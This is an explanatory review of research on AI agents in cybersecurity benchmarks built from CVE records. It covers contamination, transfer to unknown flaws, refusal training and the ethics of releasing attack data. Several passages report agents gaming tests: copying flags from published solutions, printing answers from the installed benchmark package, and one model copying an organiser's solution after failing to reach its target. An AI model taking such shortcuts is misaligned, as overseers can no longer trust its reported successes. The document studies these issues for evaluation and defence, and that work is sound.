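| | Claude Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
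| Named the right CVE, reworded version | 10% | 8% |
| Named the right CVE, disguised version | 1% | 1% |
| Completed the task, original version | 43% | 55% |
| Completed the task, reworded version | 42% | 54% |
| Completed the task, disguised version | 39% | 52% |

The disguise almost eliminated exact recall but lowered the success rate by only two or three points, so the researchers conclude that recognising a flaw is of limited help. The design is good because it compares the same flaws with and without the clues. But the agents already had the fix, which reveals most of what they could have remembered about the flaw. Recall could help much more in an exploitation task that withholds the fix.

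The small drop is also weak evidence that recall has little effect on results. The number of flaws Claude Opus 4.8 recognised fell by only nine, so losing exact recall could hardly have changed many results. If the three lost successes came from those nine tasks, recall mattered a lot for the flaws the model could recall. But the losses could equally be due to chance, since each model tried each version only once.

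The researchers decided in advance to call the effect small only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within five points of zero. A three-point drop on 100 tasks can't meet that standard, because even if only three results changed, the interval would run from about zero to seven points.

### Familiarity: slower starts on newer flaws

Luo and colleagues compared each model's performance on LiveCVEBench vulnerabilities published before and after its release. Every model did worse on the later ones except Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the Terminus-2 agent program.

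The agents' step-by-step records suggest a reason. Qwen3-Coder made its first successful edit after an average of 6.4 steps on earlier flaws and 10.3 on later ones. GPT-5.1-Codex started editing by step 6 on one earlier flaw, but on a later one it spent 34 steps exploring and ran out of time while struggling to set up tools to check its work. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models may not have memorised the fixes but were familiar with the older code.

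That is plausible, but agents would also start more slowly if the later flaws were in larger or more awkward programs. The researchers report that the mix of vulnerabilities is changing.

Dividing the flaws by release date would also understate any effect of recall. A model's training data usually ends months before its release, so some of the "earlier" flaws were new to the model too. The records run only to December 2025, so a model released that November has at most a few weeks of later flaws for comparison.

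An attacker who points a model at popular open-source software benefits from the model's familiarity with it, so a test that includes the same advantage may estimate that threat fairly. But the same score would overstate what the model could do to a company's private code.

### Looking up the answer

The best evidence on lookup comes from capture-the-flag contests, in which players attack deliberately vulnerable programs to find hidden text called a flag. Players publish their solutions afterwards, so these tasks have similar exposure to catalogue entries.

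In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) gave the D-CIPHER agent web search and tested it on 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench, a collection of contest problems from 2017 to 2023. The agent's average success rate across three models rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat. The agent copied a flag from an outside source in 63 of them and followed a published solution in the other eight. In one case, it installed the benchmark's software package, which contains every flag, and printed the answer.

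Across three models and 180 tasks, the two rates correspond to 68 and 130 successes, a gain of 62. If most of the 71 attempts worked, they could account for the whole gain. But searching isn't always cheating. On another task, the agent read general tutorials and then found the weakness in the program itself. Lee and colleagues also had the agent begin every task with a search, so an agent that searched only when stuck might copy less often.

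If the instruction in a test built from CVE records includes the identifier, the agent can look up the vulnerability even more easily, because it has the ideal search term.

### Near-duplicates within a dataset

When builders divide a dataset into training and test sets, a model can train on items almost identical to the ones it is tested on. This can happen even if each CVE record appears in only one set, because developers often make the same mistake several times in one project, and each instance may get its own record.

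He and colleagues link tasks that share a project, a CVE record or a version of the code, or that have similar fixes, and keep each linked group in one half. This is stricter, but it makes the halves less alike because all 107 Linux tasks, out of 300 in total, have to go in the same half.

Luo and colleagues report no overlap between the test sets and the 300 CVE-list vulnerabilities they added to their training data. That rules out shared records, but the two sets could still contain similar flaws from the same project. Their results give better evidence that near-duplicates don't explain most of the improvement. They trained one version of Qwen3-32B only on flaws in Python, JavaScript and Go, and its score on LiveCVEBench still rose from 5.3% to 31.1%. It solved almost ten times as many PHP tasks as before, and six C tasks where it had previously solved none. A PHP task can't be a near-copy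 of a Python one, so the model must have learned something more general.

### Why before-and-after scores can mislead

The simplest way to look for contamination is to compare scores on old and new items. Lee and colleagues entered agents in five live contests in 2025, before anyone had published solutions. The agents solved an average of 6.3% of the contest tasks, compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench. All three models were from 2024 or 2025, and they ranked in the same order on both sets.

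The live tasks may simply have been harder. Ratings on CTFtime, a website that tracks contests, suggest that the two sets were about equally difficult, but the ratings are for whole contests, not individual tasks. Lee and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of contamination.

They also told D-CIPHER not to use prior knowledge of the NYU tasks. Its success rate across two models fell from 13.6% to 9.7%, a relative drop of 29%, which they attribute largely to contamination. But an instruction can't remove what a model has memorised, and this one may also have discouraged the use of general security knowledge. The drop is therefore a poor estimate of how much the models had memorised.

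CyberGym, the benchmark of crash-triggering tasks, by contrast reports no strong effect from contamination. It includes 139 of the more recent flaws partly to check for this, but a moderate effect would be hard to detect in a group of that size. The best agent without extended reasoning solved 17.9% of the whole benchmark. At about that rate, the 95% margin of error on 139 tasks is roughly six percentage points, so even if the success rate fell by a third, the drop could be due to chance. The newest flaws also date from April 2025, so the group contains nothing recent for a model trained on later data.

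Comparisons of results before and after a training cutoff can rest on very little data. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, built 45 tasks from 40 Linux and Windows kernel vulnerabilities and ran 11 combinations of an agent program and a model. Only three of the vulnerabilities became public after at least one model's known training cutoff. Across all the combinations, there were 16 attempts at a vulnerability published after the model's cutoff, 13 of them on Windows. With so few attempts, the researchers declined to report a before-and-after rate.

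Their other results show why that was right. Without a proof of concept to start from, agents succeeded in 34 of 275 attempts on Linux and three of 220 on Windows. Suppose the later flaws were exactly as hard as the others on the same system. The expected success rate on the 16 later attempts would be

(3 × 34/275 + 13 × 3/220) / 16 ≈ 3.4%

The rate for the whole benchmark was 7.5%, so success would seem to fall by more than half after the cutoff even if contamination had no effect.

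The models also differ. Nine of the 16 later attempts were by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 31B, which have the earliest cutoffs, so the most flaws count as new for them. Neither model solved any task without a proof of concept. A pooled comparison would mostly show that Windows tasks are hard and that these two models are weak at them.

### Remedies and what they miss

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
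|---|---|---|
| Test only on flaws newer than the model | Recall of the record | Fixes published earlier, familiarity, lookup, and small samples |
| Keep adding new items | Tests that go out of date | Changes in difficulty between one version and the next |
| Remove overlapping text from training data | Copied test items | Paraphrases, and data that someone else trained on |
| Block internet access | Lookup | Everything the model learned in training |
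| Change the target on every run | Reuse of an old answer | Knowledge of the flaw and how to exploit it |
| Read the agent's steps | Answers with no attack behind them | Remembered methods that the agent then carries out |

Dated tests require researching when any useful information about each item first became public. They also lose items as new models appear. He et al. planned to compare all their models on flaws newer than every model, but by September 2026 their benchmark contained no such flaws.

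The plan for LiveCVEBench is to keep renewing its test items, which would solve the shortage of items that models haven't seen if the builders can keep up. But a model may score lower on the latest batch because the vulnerabilities are harder, not because it had already seen the older ones. Reporting results for old and new batches separately, along with the programming languages and types of software in each, would at least show how the batches differ.

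Live contests offer cleaner test items because the organisers keep the tasks secret until the start. Tests built from CVE records can't match this, since a record is public before anyone can build a task from it. But researchers get only one chance at each contest. Lee and colleagues could not repeat their runs often enough to calculate reliable confidence intervals, and nobody can test a later model under the same conditions once the solutions are published.

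The model's developer is responsible for removing text that overlaps with tests. Ovadia and colleagues first deleted source records that appear in two of their security tests. After rewriting the rest, they discarded any training sample that shared a 13-word sequence with a test. The whole process removed about 3.78% of the candidate samples.

The first step probably matters more, because a paraphrase of a test record may share no run of 13 words with it. The researchers acknowledge that reworded test material could remain. Their filter also covers only the data they added, and they didn't control the original training of the Qwen3 versions that both models started from.

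Blocking the internet is the most direct way to stop an agent from looking up answers. Jang and colleagues disabled web search, while He and colleagues, in their disguise experiment, blocked every connection except the one to the model. The resulting score measures only what the agent can do with what it already knows, whereas a real attacker's agent could search the web.

Jang and colleagues also change the target on every run. For example, an agent might have to write a particular value to a particular place in memory, with both changed each time. In six trials, their Linux checks rejected an answer from a previous run. Changing the target stops an agent from passing with a memorised final answer, but the agent could still remember how the exploit works and adapt it.

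### What the agent's steps can show

The remaining remedy is to look at how an agent reached its answer. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models from 2026 on 240 contest tasks. The agents produced 1,056 correct flags.

| How the agent got the flag | Share of correct flags |
|---|---|
| It carried out an attack | 72.9% |
| It worked out the flag by reasoning, which people confirmed | 10.9% |
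| Neither | 16.2% |

Most of the last group had little to do with contamination. In 151 cases the flag was exposed in the test environment, so the agent could read it without an attack. Only 17 cases, or 1.6% of all the flags, involved recall or lookup.

In two of these runs, the agent recalled or looked up the answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it had to study, but it called the challenge "well-known" and wrote down the correct flag. Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the website it had to attack, so it found the organisers' public solution and copied the flag from it. An ordinary test would have counted both runs as successes, although the agents never touched their targets.

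The 1.6% is a minimum because an agent that remembers a published method and carries it out leaves much the same record as one that devised it, and Milner and colleagues would count both as genuine attacks. Reading an agent's steps can therefore catch a remembered answer much more easily than a remembered approach.

Checking whether an agent captured a flag through a real attack is also laborious. Searching for suspicious commands doesn't work, because the same command can be legitimate analysis in one task and a shortcut in another. A simple detector of this kind marked as suspicious 28.2% of the flags that came from real attacks and 29.0% of those with no attack to support them. The researchers instead had language models label every step. Security experts who rechecked 92 cases agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that the agent had shown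 no attack.

### What contamination does to refusal tests

All of these studies measure task success, and none measures how contamination affects refusals. That effect could be quite different, because a model whose refusal training included the test requests, or close copies of them, would refuse those and look safer than it is. Suppose a model refuses 95% of familiar requests and 60% of new ones. If half of the test requests are familiar, it scores 77.5%, well above its rate on new ones.

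Recognising a flaw could also make a model refuse more often without any such practice. If a model's training data mentions an identifier mostly in discussions of attacks, the model might refuse any request that includes it, even an administrator's request to install the fix. It would then refuse more harmful requests, but also more legitimate ones. In a misuse test that runs the tasks, contamination could instead make an agent look less safe, since an agent that agrees to help may succeed more often if its training data included the attack.

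The CheckerBench results can't settle this because the benchmark counts a refusal as a failed task. If the disguise made a model refuse less often, any extra tasks it completed would have partly offset those it failed because it no longer recognised the flaw. Researchers could use the same three versions to test refusals if they counted refusals separately and included harmless requests about the same flaws.

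For MCP-FBAs, near-duplicates are a bigger concern than earlier exposure. The five models in the 2026 comparison came out before the builders copied the CVE list in April 2025, so the finished requests can't have been in the models' original training data. But GPT-4o reduced many different flaws to the same few goals, so similar requests may be in both the training and test sets.

Overlap between test requests and stored examples would help RAG-Pref most, because it relies on the closest stored examples. A test request to look for passwords in one program's logs might retrieve a refusal of the same request about another program. The method is supposed to work this way, and it may protect well against attacks that resemble the collection. Researchers could find out how much the reported refusal rates depend on such matches by grouping the test requests by how closely they resemble any stored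 example and scoring each group separately.

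## Testing whether results carry over to uncatalogued attacks

People who train or test agents on catalogue entries usually care about attacks that no catalogue lists. Attackers use flaws that nobody has reported, and many attacks on agents, such as deceptive tools, don't depend on a software flaw. How well a result carries over depends on how much the new attack differs from those in the data, and on whether the result is a skill, a capability score or a refusal rate.

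### Four distances from the data

| Distance | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New record | The particular flaw, but not its type | Another parser that crashes on heavily nested input |
| New type of flaw | The kind of programming mistake | A missing permission check, for a model trained on SQL injection |
| New tool set | What the agent can act on | Email or cloud storage, for a model trained on file tools |
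| No software flaw | The method of attack | Using a password that somebody left in a readable file |

The order is rough because it depends on what the training data contained. GPT-4o removed the flaw from many of the requests in MCP-FBAs, so a model trained on them has already practised on attacks that need no flaw, but it may be less familiar with requests that involve database tools. A model trained on rebuilt CVE records has used a full command line, but has practised only on tasks that contain a flaw.

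### What CVE tasks taught a repair model

The best evidence on whether skills carry over comes from the CVE-Factory project. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recordings of Claude Opus 4.5 repairing rebuilt vulnerabilities. As a control, they trained another copy on recordings from SETA, a set of 400 general command-line tasks. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Training | LiveCVEBench | PatchEval | Terminal Bench |
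|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 5.7 | 12.5 |
| 4,000 recordings of general tasks (control) | 21.7 | 14.6 | 27.5 |
| 3,000 recordings of CVE tasks in three languages | 31.1 | 19.8 | 31.3 |
| 4,000 recordings of CVE tasks in more languages | 35.8 | 23.6 | 28.8 |

The paper's headline scores, 35.8% on LiveCVEBench and 31.3% on Terminal Bench, come from two different models. The model that did best on LiveCVEBench scored 28.8% on Terminal Bench.

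On LiveCVEBench, the best CVE-trained model gained 30.5 points and the control, which was trained on other tasks, gained 16.4, so more than half of the gain did not depend on CVE records. On Terminal Bench, the control solved 22 of 80 tasks and the CVE-trained models solved 25 and 23. This is little evidence that training on vulnerabilities improved general computer work more than training on other tasks would have.

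The remaining 14-point advantage on LiveCVEBench is too large to be due to chance. Some of it may come from the greater variety of tasks, though, because the CVE recordings covered more than 1,000 tasks and the control recordings covered only 400.

Before training, Qwen3-32B took about 16 steps per task and submitted its fixes without checking them. After training, it took about 58 steps, explored the code and ran tests. These habits would help with almost any repair, which may be why the gains spread so widely.

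The model that trained only on Python, JavaScript and Go solved 59 tasks, about 29 of them in PHP and six in C. But the same type of flaw can occur in different languages. A PHP plugin and a Python website can both contain SQL injection, for example, so most of these tasks probably test transfer only over the shortest distance. The C tasks may test a longer distance, because C programs often have memory errors that are rare in Python programs. Scores for weakness classes missing from the training data would be much better evidence than these six tasks.

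LiveCVEBench also came from the same system as the training tasks, so its instructions and environments resemble theirs. PatchEval is more independent because experts built its tasks by hand. The gain on PatchEval was smaller but still substantial, and the control achieved half of it. Even PatchEval isn't fully independent, since most of the training vulnerabilities came from its training set.

Training in one kind of software work doesn't always help with another. Wang and colleagues used CyberGym to test three models that other researchers had tuned to fix ordinary software bugs. None triggered more than 2.0% of the flaws. The test didn't include the untuned versions, so it can't show whether the tuning helped a little.

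Skill at attacking may not imply skill at repair either. Endor Labs, a software security company, tested Claude Fable 5 with Claude Code on fixing vulnerabilities in real code. The model had done well on benchmarks that mostly measure attacks, but its changes passed the functional tests 59.8% of the time and the security tests only 19.0% of the time.

None of these results are about whether models refuse harmful requests. A model that has learned to explore unfamiliar code and test its work is no more likely to refuse them, and it may be more useful to the requester when it complies.

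### Withholding the description

A capability test can imitate an uncatalogued flaw by hiding its catalogue entry from the agent. Zhu and colleagues did this in one of CVE-Bench's two settings, where the agent received only the website's address, the list of outcomes that count as success and any basic instructions for using the software. In the other setting, the agent received the NVD's description of the vulnerability.

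The description roughly doubled the best success rate, from 13% to 25%, or from about five of the 40 vulnerabilities to ten. (The paper's introduction gives 13% as the result with the description, but its results section and chart give the figures as here.)

AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent program, did better without the description. Its logs showed that on those runs it found flaws that were easier to exploit than the one in the CVE record. A description can therefore direct an agent towards a harder target than it would have found on its own.

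The scores also predate the repairs to CVE-Bench's graders. Database access accounted for 68% of the successes of T-Agent, a team of specialised agents, without a description and 30% with one. The later audit found that a check for this outcome was too lenient, so T-Agent's score without a description may be more inflated than its score with one.

Hiding the description makes the task harder, but the agent still always has something to find, because the researchers chose each website for its critical flaw. Someone searching real software doesn't have that advantage and spends much of their effort on code with no serious flaw.

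CyberGym offers a similar comparison on a larger scale. GPT-4.1 triggered 9.4% of the flaws when it had a description and 3.5% when it had only the source code. Among 142 flaws disclosed after its training data ended, it triggered five without a description, which is also 3.5%. The number is small, but the matching rates give no sign that the model was relying on memory.

### Previously unknown flaws

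The strongest evidence that a capability extends beyond the catalogue is a flaw that nobody had reported. Wang and colleagues confirmed 34 of these.

Agents trying to trigger known flaws found nine unknown ones by accident. Of the 759 inputs that crashed supposedly fixed programs, 35 also crashed the newest versions. The researchers removed duplicates and studied the causes to identify the nine flaws, which had been present for an average of at least 969 days.

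The other 25 came from a deliberate search, in which the researchers gave agents the current source code of 431 projects and asked them to find any flaw they could.

| Model | Crashes | Confirmed unknown flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 56 | 22 |

Four of the flaws appear in both rows. By the time of the paper, developers had fixed ten of the 34 flaws, and four of the 34 had received CVE identifiers.

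These discoveries are real, but they required the least generalization beyond the benchmark. The projects all belong to Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which also supplied the benchmark. The same crash detectors confirmed the results, so an agent would have received no credit for finding a flaw that doesn't cause a crash.

### Where current models stand

Scores on CyberGym's main task, which gives the agent a description of the flaw, are close to their ceiling. The best score in the original paper was 22.0%, by GPT-5 on a subset of the tasks. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* reports 85.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 81.8% for the general model GPT-5.5. The security company depthfirst warns in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that a difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than better security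 skills. Such a difference could also come from the few tasks whose descriptions are too vague to locate the flaw.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) removed the vulnerability description and added a repair step. An agent receives a program's source code and has to find a flaw, produce an input that triggers it, and write a fix that doesn't break the program. The benchmark has 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects. With a limit of $10 and 90 minutes per task, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 65.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 43.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 37.9%. Without the spending limit, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 62.6%. Newer models have since overtaken all three, so these scores probably understate what agents could do by late 2026.

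Finding the flaw is harder for the models than repairing it. When the researchers supplied an input that triggered the flaw, all three models repaired more than 80% of the programs.

The benchmark accepts any flaw the agent finds, and most of the successes seem to have involved a different flaw from the catalogued one. GPT-5.4's fix stopped the catalogued crash in 22.2% of tasks. In another 43.7%, or about 400 tasks, the fix stopped the agent's own crash but not the catalogued one. These can't be counted as 400 unknown flaws, because the programs are old versions and other people may have reported many of the same flaws since. Shi and colleagues also found that some fixes only blocked the crash the agent had seen and left the underlying mistake in place. Such a fix could fail to stop the catalogued crash even if the agent had found the catalogued flaw.

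*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can turn an input that triggers a flaw into an attack that runs code without permission. The 898 tasks cover ordinary programs, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser and the Linux kernel. An attack counts as a success only if it uses the flaw the agent was given.

With two hours per task, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17.5%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13.4%). Another 69 attacks by Mythos Preview and 90 by GPT-5.5 worked by exploiting a different flaw from the one supplied. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby. Less often, it decided that the supplied flaw was useless and searched for another. The benchmark excludes these attacks from its main score, but they are better evidence about uncatalogued flaws than the successes it counts.

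The top reported ExploitGym score is now much higher. Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) reports a score of 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI released to approved users in November 2026.

| Benchmark | What the agent starts with | Best score in early tests | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Source code and a description | 22.0% (GPT-5) | 85.6% (GPT-5.5-Cyber) |
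| CyberGym-E2E | Source code | 22.6% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 65.9% (GPT-5.4) |
| ExploitGym | Source code, a description and a triggering input | 17.5% (Mythos Preview) | 48.5% (GPT-6 Cyber) |

The early CyberGym-E2E score comes from 615 tasks and the same spending limit as the later one.

Scores from different reports may not be comparable. Machine Heart reports a score of 25.95% for GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, almost twice the 13.4% in the benchmark's own paper. A longer time limit or a looser rule for success could explain the difference. If the paper had counted every working attack, including those that used other flaws, GPT-5.5 would have scored 23.4%. Part of the apparent rise from 17.5% to 48.5% may therefore come from a change in how the test was run.

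The main ExploitGym scores also come from programs with their standard protections switched off. When the researchers switched the protections on and repeated the tasks each model had solved, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 of 157 and GPT-5.5 on 21 of 120. The lower figures are a better guide to real systems, which normally have these protections.

### Whether rank has matched real discoveries

CyberGym describes its benchmark as a reliable proxy for real-world ability because GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 on it and also found more previously unknown flaws. Two models can be ranked in only two ways, so the two results could easily agree by chance.

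Later results are similar when the gap between models is large. FrontierCyber, a test from the security testing company Irregular, uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges, and found and exploited several unknown flaws. Most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the most difficult group. GPT-6 Cyber scored high on ExploitGym, and OpenAI also credits it with finding 81 severe flaws in the Firefox browser, according to Radar Digital.

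Small differences are much less informative. In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the evidence on Anthropic's Mythos models and noted that many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated. A large difference in the two models' ability to develop exploits appeared only on newer tests such as ExploitGym.

Counts of discovered vulnerabilities are hard to interpret because they depend on how much somebody spent and where they looked. CVE reports rose after Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, but so did spending on the search. Epoch AI therefore judged the improvement in discovery to be unclear, though it judged the improvement in exploit development to be real and large.

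Scoring rules can also change how models rank. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model, did worse than the general GPT-5.6 Sol when asked to find and report flaws in a code repository. OpenAI says this happened because the specialised model sometimes wrote shorter reports, and the test gave marks for report quality.

Agents score lower on unpublished tasks than on CyberGym. BB Arena (2026) tests agents on 100 private web applications built from its own security research, without giving them source code or hints. In late November, Claude Opus 5 led with 22 solved, followed by Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 21 each. BB Arena sells similar applications as training data, so it has an interest in showing that they are difficult for models. The low scores also can't be attributed to novelty alone, because an agent has to complete all four stages of an attack to solve a task.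 Still, the results are evidence against expecting a model that scores 80% on CyberGym to break into most unfamiliar websites.

These benchmarks barely test attacks that need no software flaw, since nearly every success requires a crash or unauthorised code. Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to complete a series of steps, come closer because the steps often include using stolen passwords or badly chosen settings. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest range the UK's AI Security Institute had built. The result shows that these models can carry out a long attack, but not that a catalogue-based score would have predicted it.

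OpenAI says a model reaches "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk, by developing working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or by devising and carrying out new attack strategies against such targets. A test built from the catalogued flaws in CVE records can suggest that a model is approaching this level, but evaluators have to try the model on current software to find out whether it has reached it.

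### Refusals tested at the shortest distance

The evidence on refusals is much weaker. The test requests in MCP-FBAs come from different CVE records than the training requests, but the same pipeline produced both, for the same file tools. Near-duplicates are likely, so some test requests may be closer to the training data than even requests based on a new record of a known type would normally be.

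Halloran leaves tests of wider transfer to future work, including tests on requests that involve network, cloud and database tools, and tests against adversaries who know which examples the defence has stored. The paper reports no test on agent attacks that another team built. The refusal rates, which reach 97% for one model, therefore apply to new requests from the same source.

RAG-Pref, the method that retrieves examples, made its gains on general conversation tests using a different collection of answers. Those gains show that the method can work with other data, but not that a collection of file attacks protects an agent that controls a cloud account.

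Independently built attacks are available. The direct requests in AdvCLI would suit a first test because people wrote them for an agent with a full command line, and many of the attacks need no software flaw. MCP-SafetyBench would be less suitable because most of its attacks come from deceptive tools, and an agent should ignore those tools without refusing the user's task.

ExploitGym provides some evidence about refusals in current commercial models, although that wasn't its purpose. With the companies' safety filters switched off, GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the 898 tasks on safety grounds. With OpenAI's usual filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before its first tool call. Because the filters are separate from what the model learned in training, a developer who saw only the second result could mistake the filters' blocks for the model's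 own refusals. The test also has no harmless tasks, so it can't measure how often the filters would stop a defender.

### Why retrieval should help less with unfamiliar requests

RAG-Pref always retrieves the stored examples closest to a request, even if none are very close. It would still return examples of file operations for a request about a cloud account.

The method compares the request with stored answers, and the stored attacks are sequences of calls to file tools. A request for the same kind of theft through another tool would resemble these attacks less, so the search might return examples with a different goal.

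Halloran's proof measures how much information the examples carry about the model's answer. If the examples have no bearing on the request, they should carry little, and the model will answer much as it would have without them. A simplified formula shows what this would do to the refusal rate:

r = r₀ + s × (r₁ − r₀)

Here r₀ is the refusal rate without examples, r₁ is the rate with closely matching ones, and s is the share of the benefit that remains, from 1 for very similar requests to 0 for unrelated ones. Llama-3.1-8B refused 35% of the test requests without examples and 95% with them. It would refuse 65% if half the benefit remained and 35% if none did. Halloran's results give no value of s for requests from outside the dataset.

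The fall might be slower than this suggests, because any refusal in a model's instructions could make it more cautious, whatever the refusal was about. But this caution would extend to harmless requests, so the model would also refuse some ordinary work. Researchers could measure this effect by giving the model randomly chosen examples instead of the closest ones.

How much the bad examples help also depends on the collection, so the gain from one collection is a poor predictor of the gain from another. On the general conversation tests, adding bad answers to the good ones accounted for less than 0.7% of the total change in the model's word probabilities. Halloran attributes this to the good and bad answers being similar. In MCP-FBAs, a refusal and a series of tool calls are very different, and the bad examples made a large difference to refusals.

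### Attack goals or the generator's style

There is a reasonable argument that refusals should carry over, because attackers use many different software flaws to reach a few goals, such as stealing passwords, keeping access to a machine or running their own code. ATT&CK is useful to defenders because intruders keep returning to the same methods. A model that learned to recognise attackers' goals should refuse a request to steal passwords whatever program or tool it involves. The small Llama model's published refusal to search Ambari's logs fits this argument, because the reason it gave was a lack of permission, which would apply equally well to an email account.

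A sceptic would argue that the model may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style, since Claude wrote all the harmless requests. Earlier refusal training seems to have had a similar weakness. Halloran built the dataset because Llama 3 models refused requests for remote access that contained words such as "hack", but accepted the same requests without those words. The models had apparently learned to react more to the vocabulary of attacks than to the attacks' goals.

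The results of preference training count against both arguments. After training alone, every model refused fewer than half of the test requests, although GPT-4o had written those too. A model that had thoroughly learned GPT-4o's style, or had learned to recognise the goals, should have refused more of them.

With retrieval, it is less clear whether results carry over to uncatalogued attacks, because a high refusal rate could come from a match in goal, wording or both. The sceptical case is stronger for now because it relies only on known features of the dataset, while the optimistic case depends on a kind of transfer that Halloran did not test.

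The success of CVE-Factory's training doesn't change this, because a repair has to pass tests that run the program, and a model can't pass them by imitating the style of a good fix. But a response counts as a correct refusal if it reads like one, even if the model objected to the tone of the request.

Two small sets of new requests would help decide between the explanations. In one, people would write harmful requests with the same goals as those in MCP-FBAs. In the other, GPT-4o would write harmless requests about the same products, in the same friendly tone. A model that recognises goals should refuse the harmful requests and help with the harmless ones, while a model that relies on GPT-4o's style would tend to do the opposite. If the model passed, researchers could repeat the test with email or cloud tools and compare the refusal rates.

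## Deciding what to publish

Halloran published the MCP-FBAs dataset, so outsiders could run new tests of it. The same files are available to anyone who wants a model to carry out the attacks. Attack data is dual-use, meaning it can serve defence or attack, so builders have to decide how much to release and to whom.

### Defence and attack from the same data

Preference training on MCP-FBAs teaches refusal because the data labels refusals as preferred and attacks as dispreferred. If someone swapped the labels, the same training would reward the attacks and discourage refusal.

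Leaving out the attack answers would reduce this risk but make the data less useful, because DPO and RAG-Pref both rely on them. An attacker would also gain little from swapping the marks, since the original models refused fewer than half of the test requests.

Executable tasks are riskier because they come with evidence that the attack works. A developer can use a CVE-Factory task to reward a model for repairing the flaw or for triggering it. Researchers have used CVE records to train models to write exploits.

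### What five projects release

| Project | What it publishes | What it leaves out or changes | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-FBAs | Requests, answers and training code | The models trained to refuse | The models carry a higher risk of misuse than the data |
| CVE-Factory | Code, tasks and trained models, with a research-only licence for the data | Leaves out unpatched flaws and tones down high-risk proofs of concept | To keep others from turning the data into weapons |
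| CVE-GENIE | The framework, exploits, verifiers and agents' logs | Flaws without a public patch | Defenders gain more than attackers |
| AdvCLI | Tasks and their test environment | Real targets, real passwords and instructions meant for outside systems | The benchmark is for defensive testing |
| ExploitGym | Tasks built from patched flaws in public sources | Newly found flaws, until a patch exists or 90 days pass | Testing shows how large the risk is |

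Ullah and colleagues address the risk most directly. They acknowledge that attackers could use CVE-GENIE, but argue that releasing it will "level the playing field" for defenders. None of the five ethics statements includes an estimate of how much release would help attackers or defenders.

Even so, these projects report more precautions than is usual in research on agents for attacking computer systems. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) audited 54 papers that present such agents, excluding benchmarks. Of these, 57% mentioned dual use, but only 15% reported a concrete measure against it. Researchers had published the code for 39% of the papers and withheld or restricted it for security reasons for 7%. Another 43% did not mention whether code was available.

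By contrast, 91% of the papers explained how the researchers kept the experiment itself safe. AdvCLI, for example, used an isolated network and fake passwords. Such precautions protect outsiders while the test runs, but do little once someone has downloaded the tasks. Many of the tasks describe methods that would work on an ordinary Linux machine.

Publication rules are becoming stricter. Happe and Cito list six security conferences that reserve the right to reject papers over ethics, and one of them, USENIX Security, requires researchers to list their safeguards or the risks they have not addressed. A looser conference checklist, reproduced in *KaliBench* (2026), recommends usage rules, access restrictions or safety filters for high-risk models but calls only for a good-faith effort.

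### What a patch doesn't cover

CVE-Factory, CVE-GENIE and ExploitGym all exclude unpatched flaws. Ullah and colleagues say this "prevents the attackers from using our reproduced CVEs" against people's systems, but a patch protects only the machines that have it.

A fix may also have to reach many copies of the same code. The sqlparse record, for example, lists a later notice from Debian, a Linux system that distributes its own copy of the library. Even after an upgrade, sensitive data may still be exposed, like the passwords left in Ambari's old logs.

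Some official patches don't fully work, including 18 that CyberGym's tests exposed. Most of ExploitGym's tasks on ordinary programs come from CyberGym, so ExploitGym's claim that every flaw has a patch depends partly on fixes that nobody has tested as thoroughly.

Publishing an exploit for a patched flaw adds little if one is already public. But roughly half of the flaws that CVE-GENIE rebuilt had no proof of concept available. For many of these, the release probably gives attackers something new, though a skilled attacker could often work out the flaw from the patch. The release also lets administrators check whether their systems are vulnerable.

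The exclusion applies only to the published cases. CVE-GENIE and CVE-Factory also release the software that generated those cases, so a user can run it on records the builders would have left out.

ExploitGym's 90-day limit comes from ordinary software disclosure. It gives developers a reason to hurry, but if they miss the deadline, details of an unpatched flaw may become public. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites Shevlane and Dafoe's 2020 warning against applying software disclosure norms wholesale to AI. They argue that whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders depends on the field.

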